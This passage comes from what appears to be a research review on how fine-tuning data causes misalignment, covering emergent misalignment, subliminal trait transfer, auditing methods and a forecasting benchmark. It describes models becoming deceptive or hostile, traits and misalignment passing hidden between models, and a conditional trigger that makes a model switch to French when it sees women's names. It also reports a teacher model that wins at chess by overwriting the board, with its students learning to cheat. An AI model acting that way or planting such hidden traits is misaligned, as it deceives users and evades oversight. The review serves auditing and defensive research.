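Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of form more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by rewriting datasets in a new format while keeping the content. In one of their medical examples, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects eligibility to give blood, and the assistant wrongly replies that it rules out donating for at least six months. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function and the assistant puts the false rule in the code. A program that sorts data by subject would label both versions as medicine, but changes of this kind cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues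 found that conversational advice caused more misalignment than code, and they point out that it also looks more like the test questions.

Differences in answer length can mislead researchers about why a model's behaviour changed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to correct the misalignment from the first round, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again, which showed that the apparent effect of the safe advice came largely from its length.

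### Answers that contradict what a model believes

Wrong answers differ in how sharply they conflict with what a model has already learned. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conflict causes misalignment, even when the answers are harmless to a human reader. The paper defines how strongly a model believes an answer by how much probability the model gives it in a multiple-choice question, or by how closely the model's activations resemble those for true statements.

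The researchers asked the model Qwen3.6-27B for wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then asked it three times to make them more wrong. They sorted the answers into five levels. An answer at the mildest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the most extreme might say it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. Copies of the model trained on the mildest wrong mathematics gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time, compared with over 60% for copies trained on the most extreme. Misalignment rose with more extreme wrong answers in all four subjects.

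Those results alone can't separate the effect of disbelief from that of absurdity, since the answers a model believes least are also the silliest. They are also in some tension with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. Part of the disagreement may come from scoring, because Wang and colleagues counted satirical or absurd replies as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

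A second experiment kept the false claims the same but varied whether the model writing the answers believed them. The team took 12 recent news events and created two datasets for each, with the same false outcome in both. For one, they told the model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave it a detailed story in which the outcome was true. They removed the instructions and stories before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

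The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Models trained on it also tended to represent the false outcome as true, whereas models trained on the other version often stated the false outcome but still represented the real one as true. Within the first version, the correlation between this lingering belief and misalignment was 0.96. Training on true versions of the same material did not change the rate of misalignment. But a simple word-counting program could distinguish the two false versions by their wording, so belief may not be the only cause.

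Ordinary filters were almost no help in detecting the risk. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and persona vectors responded to falsehood but not to the difference in risk between datasets. An auditor could instead ask the model a dataset's questions before training and count how often it strongly prefers an answer other than the dataset's. This check would also flag true updates, such as an election result the model has not learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think such updates might carry the same risk, but they did not test events from after the model's training.

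### Patterns across separate blocks of data

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many blocks, each meant to teach one thing. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn accidental connections between how a prompt looks and how to respond. They studied Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2 whose fine-tuning data is public.

One block of about 11,000 prompts in Tülu 3's training data teaches the model to challenge users and reject false assumptions. Around 250 of them follow the pattern of "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", where the correct response is that he didn't. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these examples, or added questions about real inventions, false denials became less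 common. Removing the rest of the block also lowered the model's general tendency to contradict people.

Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formal prose by writing a program, which is another accident of its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset. Only 220 prompts tell the model who made it, but they were enough to make it claim that Ai2 had also made other companies' models.

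Commercial models have similar faults. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. Murray and colleagues found such cases with a program that searches for prompts that trigger a chosen fault, so their counts don't show how often an ordinary user would see one.

Most of these faults are too narrow to count as a change in character, though a habit of contradicting people comes close. They matter for auditing because a dataset can have a misleading pattern even when each item is correct and each block is sensible. To find the pattern, an auditor has to compare blocks and count which words and formats occur with which kinds of response. Murray and colleagues did this by working backwards from faults they had already seen, but before training, nobody knows which of the many patterns in the data a model will pick up.

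### Training settings and the choice of model

The same dataset can have very different effects depending on how thoroughly a model learns it. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the training data fell. They also trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. When the model had learned the advice equally well, no schedule had preserved its general behaviour much better than the others. If a model learns one topic faster than another, that topic can therefore look more dangerous after the same number of steps, so topics should be compared at a similar loss.

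A model's tendencies before fine-tuning also have some influence on how it behaves afterwards. Across 1,414 everyday questions, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.30 between the harmlessness scores of misaligned models and those of the original pretrained model. The models' activations on a question before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. An auditor can therefore partly predict where problems will appear, but the pretrained model's behaviour is only a weak guide.

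Models also differ greatly in how easily they become misaligned. Domingues and colleagues gave their eight models the same training and scored each model's susceptibility as its average rise in misconduct across the thirteen datasets, divided by the largest possible rise. Scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relationship with model size. Ministral's score may partly reflect lost ability, because its results on capability tests fell by nearly 7 percentage points. Qwen3.8's low score may result from the training method, which updated only part of each model and reached the attention layers in just a quarter of Qwen3.8's 64 layers. The researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

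Deception rose in every model, though only slightly in Qwen3.8. In Gemma-4-31B, which hardly changed otherwise, it rose by 43% of the possible increase. That is a smaller absolute rise than it sounds, because most of the models were already fairly deceptive on this test.

The choice of test questions can hide such changes. After training on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original insecure-code study was 0.00, but the score for discrimination rose by 18% of the possible increase. After training on wrong mathematics, that rate was also 0.00, but the score for deception rose by 31% of the possible increase.

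That last result is very different from the rate of over 60% that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues got from wrong mathematics on a similar set of questions. They used a different model, a learning rate five times as high and, at the top level, answers that made no sense. No one has tested which of these differences matters most. A risk rating for a dataset will mean little unless it specifies the model and the settings.

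### Four explanations and what to measure

#### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues explain these results with the persona selection model, which extends the picture of a model choosing among characters to fine-tuning. Each training example makes the model's usual character, the Assistant, more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. A simplified version of the idea uses Bayes' rule:

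*p*(character | prompt, response) ∝ *p*(character) × *p*(response | character, prompt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is a competent helper with probability 0.95 and a saboteur with probability 0.05. When asked for ordinary code, the helper writes an insecure program 2% of the time and the saboteur does so 80% of the time. One insecure answer then raises the probability of the saboteur to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.019), or about 0.68. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters supply it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 0.05. This calculation reproduces the difference between the insecure-code dataset and its teaching control. The same reasoning applies to the bird names, which are far more likely to come from a nineteenth-century writer than a modern one.

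An auditor who accepts this explanation should ask what kind of person would write these answers to these prompts. The auditor can do this without a training run, but the question may have too many plausible answers. The author of insecure code could be malicious, careless or joking, and each would suggest a different side effect. It is also easy to choose the right character after seeing the result. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains.

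#### A feature for toxic characters

Wang and colleagues looked for the selected character inside GPT-4o by examining the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Boosting this "toxic persona" feature made the original model give villainous answers, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. Several of the other nine represented sarcasm, which suggests that bad advice can also push a model towards a character who is joking.

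On this account, an auditor should measure how active the feature is before and after a short trial of the training. When 5% of the examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

The method depends on having found the right feature, and a detector built from one kind of bad data may fail on another. Li and colleagues tested the related claim that models misaligned by different datasets share a common direction in their activations. Directions from medical and financial advice were similar in the model Olmo 3.1, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. Directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice reduced its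 misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

#### A loss of distinct characters

According to Costa and Vicente, harmful fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models play 100 people and answer 30 questions about morality ten times as each person. After training on insecure code, the share of GPT-4o's answers that gave the lowest or highest possible rating rose from 19% to 73%, making its characters cruder. Characters also became less consistent when answering the same question repeatedly, with a measure of this consistency falling by 75% on average across four models.

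Training on secure code caused much of the same damage. GPT-4o gave extreme ratings 48% of the time afterwards, and the consistency measure fell by an average of 60% across the four models. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from this kind of fine-tuning in general. Scores on a broad knowledge test did not fall detectably, so the models had not simply become less capable. In Qwen3, the activations for 1,000 different characters also varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

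Costa and Vicente think this collapse can happen alongside a shift towards a darker character. To detect the collapse, an auditor would give a trained model a range of roles and measure how distinct and stable they are. The secure-code results show that this test needs a matched control, because without one it will flag almost any fine-tuning.

#### Ordinary learning from similar examples

Li and colleagues argue that the model learns a harmful way of responding and applies it most to prompts that resemble the training prompts, rather than switching to a general evil character. To test this, they measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset,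 compared with −0.07 in the models before fine-tuning.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes a lot of noise, and reported the correlation at the layer of each model where it was strongest. In the medical, financial and sports datasets, though not the insecure-code dataset, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

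Their case against an evil character has a similar weakness. When they instructed models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harm was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after harmful fine-tuning. But the correlation under that instruction ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, and in Olmo 3.1 it was almost the same as after fine-tuning. The two explanations may also be compatible, since a model could adopt a bad character more readily in situations that resemble its training.

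An auditor can measure distance with only the original model. But distance depends on the prompts, so datasets of good and bad medical advice with the same questions would get the same distances. Distance can help an auditor decide where to look for side effects, but the auditor needs another method to establish whether the answers are likely to cause any.

### Shifts during a conversation

A model's character can also shift during a conversation, without any training. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon and reasons less well when it does, and that Claude models express distress after repeated requests for harmful content. Lu and colleagues, cited by Costa and Vicente, found a direction in activation space that tracks how strongly a model expresses its usual Assistant character. A researcher could use such a direction to see which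 subjects move a model away from that character during a conversation.

A subject that changes a model's character in conversation might also do so when it appears in training data, because conversation and training can act on the same internal features. Wang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which is also highly active when a user tries to get around a model's restrictions by giving it a role to play.

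But a conversation does not change the model's parameters, so the next one starts from the usual character. Fine-tuning does change them, in a direction that depends on the responses in the data. Even if long conversations with distressed users make a model drift, training it on thousands of steady, sensible replies to such users might make it more stable.

Li and colleagues compared the effect of putting eight harmful answers in a model's prompt with that of fine-tuning on insecure code. Both made the models' answers more harmful, but on different prompts. After fine-tuning, harm was greatest on prompts that resembled the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and harm. With the examples in the prompt, harm tended to increase with distance, with an average correlation of +0.43. The eight answers were not about code, so the comparison is inexact, but it doesn't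 support the idea that a topic's effect in conversation predicts its effect in training.

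## Traits carried by data that never mentions them

A careful reader of the insecure-code or bird-name data could notice the flaws or the old vocabulary, even without foreseeing their effect. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data on an unrelated subject, and a careful reader would see nothing unusual in that data.

### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first described the effect, and the journal *Nature* published the full version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. The main experiment has four steps:

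1. The researchers turn a copy of a language model into a teacher by giving it a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation. The prompt tells it to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and it replies with more numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discard every reply that doesn't fit a strict format, so that only numbers remain.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt, and ask it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

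According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the published version, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite did so 12% of the time. The second student is a matched control whose data came from the same model doing the same task, so the gap of about 48 points comes from the teacher's trait.

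Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In another version, the teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment in the reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

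To check whether the filters had missed some hint of the trait, Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, put examples into a model's prompt, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Stronger evidence against such a hint comes from changing the student model. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to a Qwen2.5 model. If the numbers had contained a readable hint about owls, the Qwen model should have been able to learn from it too. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

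### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why shared starting weights matter. The main argument is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its output and the teacher's.

Suppose both models start from the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For an input *x*, the teacher's output changes by approximately *J*(*x*)Δ, where the matrix *J*(*x*) records how strongly each weight affects each output. This is also the gap that the student has to close. One small step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

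student's step = η *J*(*x*)ᵀ *J*(*x*) Δ

To see whether this step points towards or away from the teacher's change, multiply the two weight by weight and add up the results:

Δ · (student's step) = η ‖*J*(*x*)Δ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. The length is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect the output for that input. If the teacher's change came from a training step towards naming owls, a step on numbers also makes the student better at naming owls, or at least no worse. The same holds for the usual language-model loss when the student imitates the teacher's full set of probabilities.

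An invented example shows what the theorem does and doesn't guarantee. The teacher and student are models that each take two inputs, multiply each input by its own weight, and add the results. Both start with weights (0, 0), and the teacher then moves to (1, 2). For the input (3, −1), the teacher's output is 1 and the student's is 0. One training step toward the teacher's output, with a step size of 0.1, moves the student to (0.3, −0.1). The student's second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the overall distance between the two models' weights has fallen from 2.24 to 2.21.

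If the teacher and student start with different weights, the gap between their outputs partly reflects that difference, and a training step can move the student toward the teacher or away from it. This is consistent with the failed transfer with Qwen. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier, where the student learned to recognise handwritten digits without seeing any or training on the outputs that stand for digits.

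The theorem covers only one tiny training step, but a real student takes many steps on sampled and filtered text. It doesn't determine how large the effect will be or which traits will show. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the owl experiment, only the teacher's prompt had changed, so the theorem applies there only by analogy.

### What the numbers carry

One explanation is that the signal lies at particular positions in the data. When a teacher model that loves owls continues a list of numbers, a teacher that loves cats would have chosen most of the same numbers. The two would differ at a few positions, which Schrodi and colleagues named divergence tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that leaving these tokens out of the training loss removed most of the effect. This shows where the signal is,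 but doesn't explain how training on those numbers makes a student model fond of owls.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how numbers can transmit a preference for an animal. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, much as adding a steering vector would. The student learns a similar shift to imitate the resulting numbers, and this shift affects both the numbers it writes and the animal it names.

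The researchers tested both halves of this account in two small open models. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its student acquired almost none of the trait. The trait did pass to the student when they replaced the teacher's system prompt with the direction. Undoing the learned shift inside a trained student removed more than half of its new preference.

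This account also helps to predict which traits will pass to a student. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how well each animal's direction worked as a steering vector with how much of the trait a student learned, and found a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5. Steering could not induce the trait at all for four of the animals, including raccoons and frogs, and students did not learn it for those animals either. The account is also consistent with the failure of traits to pass between different models, because each model represents owls by its own direction, and the side effects of that direction on numbers are specific to the model.

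The theorem is a limited guide to what happens in practice. It assumes plain gradient descent, which failed to pass on the trait in one experiment. The student needed an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately. Without that scaling, a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal.

A third account doesn't need a teacher to write anything. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an ordinary preference dataset and choose which pairs to keep. For a trait described by a system prompt *s*, they score each response *r* to a prompt *p* by how much *s* raises its probability:

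score = log *p*(*r* | *p*, *s*) − log *p*(*r* | *p*)

A preference pair's score is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student model on them without the system prompt.

Most pairs have nothing to do with the trait, but nearly all lean slightly towards or away from it. In an invented example, each of 10,000 selected pairs pushes the model 0.05 units towards the trait and about 1 unit at random in either direction. The small pushes add up to 500 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 100. Syla and Li (2026) derive this effect in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes on a lecture by one of the researchers, by assuming that a model's log-probabilities depend on only about 10,000 underlying dimensions. Under that assumption, a system prompt and a training example can push the model along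 the same dimensions.

The method made student models answer in Spanish after training on data that contained no Spanish. It also worked for animal preferences and an "evil ruler" persona. Unlike the number lists, the selected pairs affected models from other families. A plausible reason is that models trained on similar text share many associations between ordinary phrases, whereas their associations between owls and three-digit numbers are accidental.

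The three accounts mostly fit together, since one locates the signal, another describes what the student learns from it, and the third explains why faint signals can be enough. But the steering-vector account is probably incomplete, because some of what students have learned is too complex for a single added direction to produce.

### From favourite animals to skills and cheating

A liking for owls is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student can pick up something more complicated. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill no model could have learned from pretraining. They then trained the student on the teacher's word lists and answers to general instructions, after removing all digits and task-related words. The student's predictions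 explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula.

A steering vector optimised for the task matched the student on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, the vector explained only 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%. The student had therefore learned something that a single direction did not capture.

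Dubiński and colleagues, however, trained the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at each position, which carry more information than text. A student trained only on the words the teacher wrote learned the answer format but none of the skill. A second skill, counting letters, did transfer through text alone. After training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, a student's accuracy rose from 27% to 44%, and to 60% in a version that trained only the attention layers. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 27%.

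In an experiment closer to the risks that concern auditors, a teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained only on numbers, yet responded in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. A developer who tested the student without any women's names would have missed this behavior.

The other teacher cheated at chess. It played against a program so strong that it could win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces, and it tried to do so every time. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of teachers without the cheating direction. These students also learned from the teacher's probabilities, so the result applies most directly to a company that trains one of its models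 to imitate another.

### Faithful paraphrases

Rewritten text is a more common kind of training data than number lists. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates while a system prompt told it to love a particular animal. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less.

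Students trained on the paraphrases named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a control group whose teacher had no favourite, and eagles 11 points more often. The gains for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the result for owls could have been due to chance.

The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The student still came to like dolphins, by 18 points more than the control. With hostile sentences about eagles, the gain was 13 points. Neutral paraphrases of the same sentences caused no rise, so mentioning the animals often wasn't enough to produce the effect. An auditor who read this data for its topic and attitude would have wrongly predicted that the student would like the animals less. The paraphrases may contain slight softening that the checks missed, but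 the researchers found it in fewer than 0.5% of the samples they examined.

Subliminal learning of this kind probably doesn't explain why model-written answers did more damage than human-written web pages in the experiment by Vetter and colleagues, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and the students were Gemma models, which have a different base model. But ordinary prose can sometimes pass an attitude from one model family to another. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to transfer favourable attitudes toward Catholicism, Stalin and New York City. Gisler and colleagues point out that traces of those subjects survived the filters, so an auditor could look for them.

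### Scores, images and missing numbers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so a biased teacher does not have to write any of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen student models write lists of invented words or numbers, which a judge biased towards one animal then scored. They compared each student with another that had the same starting point but a judge biased towards a different animal.

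The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, type of list, pair of animals and way of giving the judge its preference, and established that the preference had passed to the student in 17 of them. The typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and in several cases the student's answers hardly changed. The researchers detected no transfer from judges in the other model family. They also report that judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed those tendencies into students' answers. This finding matters more for an audit than the animal preferences do.

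Amjith and colleagues found that a trait learned from numbers can show up in pictures. They trained a model that handles both text and images on a teacher's number lists, then used it to interpret prompts for an image generator. Prompts such as "A predator." or "My favorite animal." produced the teacher's animal 4 to 9 percentage points more often. Favourite colours and art styles barely affected the pictures.

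A student model can learn the teacher's subject without its attitude. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of a teacher that loved cats (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The attitude did pass for crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. So for some subjects, a harmless-looking dislike in the teacher could become a liking in the student.

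Training data can instill a trait even without a teacher model or biased text. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) filled their training data with numbers from a random number generator. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's preference for elephants, then excluded the 27% estimated to lower it most. The excluded numbers stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them. A small Llama model's rate of naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%, while excluding numbers chosen at random left the rate almost unchanged.

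The account by Aden-Ali and colleagues makes this preliminary result easier to understand, since both methods select faint signals that point in the same direction. The numbers that worked best differed between models and even between training runs with different random seeds, so the effect is unlikely to arise by accident. But the result shows that a random dataset can still steer a model, depending on which parts of it the model trains on.

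### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A number called the rank limits how complex the addition can be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that traits transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when training updated every weight. It concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable side effect of LoRA.

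Traits also pass at high ranks and when training updates every weight, given a learning rate suited to each rank and up to a million number lists instead of 10,000. The small datasets in most experiments may therefore make the risk to full-scale training look lower than it is.

Nief and colleagues found that, at one rank, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 13% when they removed that prompt. The original rate was 9%. A developer who tests a model without its training prompt could therefore miss the trait.

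An audit can also miss a change by testing for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher model with one favourite changed a student model's preference for each of 30 related things. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of cases, at least one of the other 29 options gained more than the teacher's favourite. Chance would give 97%, so the signal is partly specific to the trait, but a test for the exact trait would often understate the change.

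### What an auditor can check instead

An auditor sorting by topic would label the owl data as numbers and approve it, and reading it more closely would not help. The auditor needs to know where the data came from. The published version of the owl study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, recommends examining where models and training data came from as well as behaviour. Gisler and colleagues likewise suggest tracking which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

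An audit should first establish whether the model that wrote the data and the student share a base model, because the risk of invisible transfer is greatest when they do. The record would also need to include the writing model's system prompt and any steering. In the owl experiment, the teacher had a normal model's weights and its love of owls came from its system prompt, so a later test without that prompt would find nothing. The record would also need to name the judge that scored the attempts in reinforcement learning and the rule that selected or masked examples. If the record omitted that rule, the elephant experiment would look like harmless training on random numbers.

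An auditor who tests the model that wrote the data has to guess what to test for. The teacher that switched to French, for example, would pass any test that contained no women's names. Two recent methods are therefore designed to recover an unknown trait from its effects. Another possibility is to average a model's activations over a whole dataset.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt that makes the dataset probable. If a teacher wrote the data under a system prompt, then in theory no other prompt makes that data more probable. SALVE first finds a list of vectors that works as a prompt but doesn't correspond to words. It then asks the model to put this prompt into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. The recovered text named the teacher's favourite animal in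 18 of 20 runs on number lists. Seven other methods, which did not ask the model to describe such a prompt, never named the animal.

SALVE can run before anyone trains a student. It also recovered descriptions of sycophancy and misalignment from preference pairs selected with the scoring method of Aden-Ali and colleagues. It may struggle with traits that a short prompt can't express. Dubiński and colleagues found no prompt that reproduced the skills their students had learned.

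### Finding an unknown trait in the weights

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. Their method, STIFLE, relies on a difference in consistency. A trait that affects everything a teacher writes should change every student in much the same way, whereas the skills in the data vary from task to task. The procedure is as follows:

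1. The teacher writes several datasets for different tasks.
2. The auditor fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in its weights.
3. The auditor computes the average change and how much the changes vary in each direction.
4. Dividing the average by the variance makes the most consistent direction stand out.
5. The auditor exaggerates the model's change along that direction and looks for odd behaviour in its answers.

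The estimated direction is *S*⁻¹ times the average change, where *S* is the covariance matrix of the changes. An invented example with three datasets shows why multiplying by *S*⁻¹ matters.

| Direction (all figures invented) | Change from each dataset | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1, 0.8, 1.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |

The average change is mostly skill, but after the division the trait is about 60 times as prominent.

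The researchers tested STIFLE on ten tasks, including number lists, code, mathematics, news summaries and lists of musical instruments. They held out one task at a time and estimated the trait direction from the other nine. Removing that direction from the model trained on the held-out task suppressed its preference for the teacher's animal, with little or no loss of performance on the task. When they instead moved the model's weights far along the direction, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An auditor could therefore discover the trait without knowing what to ask about. Moving the weights even further made the model incoherent.

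STIFLE returns a direction even when the teacher has no unwanted trait. A teacher's phrasing might be as consistent as its preferences, so a person still has to interpret the result. The method also requires several datasets from the same teacher and a training run on each, so it works as a trial before the main training rather than a check on a single file. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences, in one 7-billion-parameter model with small LoRA adapters, and used the same system prompt for every task. They have not tested traits that appear only under certain conditions, like the switch to French, which might not leave the consistent change that the method detects.

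## Predicting side effects by reading the data

Unlike the owl numbers, the insecure code had flaws that a reader could see, but even specialists did not foresee the effects of training on it. Before publishing the experiment, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's hostility to humans and its mention of Hitler, according to a description quoted in Boing Boing (2025). Owain Evans, a co-author, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that would have predicted the result.

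That small survey covered a single experiment. In autumn 2026, two teams tested prediction on a much larger scale using LLM auditors, language models that read a dataset and predict what training on it would do. One team found that leading models did little better than chance, while the other found that a leading model did far better than human experts.

### The alignment forecasting benchmark

In September 2026, Chen, Lee and colleagues published a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions in *Alignment Forecasting*. Each question specifies a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster estimates the probability that training the model on the dataset would meaningfully increase that failure. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

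Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 flawed answers in one field, such as sycophantic business advice or medical answers with invented statistics. The team kept only answers that a language model used as a safety monitor would not flag as unsafe. Six datasets each contain 1,000 correct answers, on astronomy, geography, law, music theory, education and health. The other sixteen come from two public collections of ordinary training conversations. In ten of those sixteen, flawed examples make up 10% to 50% of the data.

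To measure each failure mode, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each. In one, a user asks whether putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and the sycophantic option praises the idea. Each model answers every question 20 times, before and after fine-tuning.

A failure counts as having emerged only if it passes two tests. First, the rise in misaligned answers has to be statistically significant when the researchers compare the same 200 questions before and after training. With so many questions, a rise of half a percentage point can pass, so the second test sets a minimum size. The researchers fine-tune the same model on the six datasets of correct answers and record how much the failure rate drifts. The threshold is

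threshold = average drift + *K* × standard deviation of the drift

where they choose *K* for each model so that harmless data crosses the threshold at most 5% of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's rate of sycophantic answers rises by 5 points after training on business advice. If harmless data raises it by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and *K* is 3, the threshold is 3.4 points and sycophancy has emerged.

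The second test partly serves as a matched control, since it discounts changes that fine-tuning causes regardless of content. But it also discounts any effect that the six harmless subjects share, because the threshold includes that effect. The flawed datasets also differ from the harmless ones in topic and style as well as quality. The benchmark therefore measures the effects of flawed answers much better than the effects of subject matter.

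### From four inputs to a probability

Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that combines four numbers, all available before anyone trains the target model on the new dataset.

| Input | Where it comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (*α*) | How often this failure emerged in earlier training runs on other datasets | +0.96 |
| Coherence (*γ*) | How deliberately the data pushes towards this failure, as scored by a language model | −0.50 |
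| Broad spillover (*B*) | The dataset's highest coherence score for any of the failure modes | +2.40 |
| Starting rate (*b*) | How often the target model already picks the misaligned answers | −0.19 |

To produce the coherence score, GPT-5 first searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 rows and writes a report of at most 200 words on any bad patterns and how common they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the rows, and scores each failure mode from 0 to 100. For the sycophantic business advice, GPT-5 reported that nearly every answer endorsed the user's premise and that 60–70% made risky or ethically dubious tactics seem normal.

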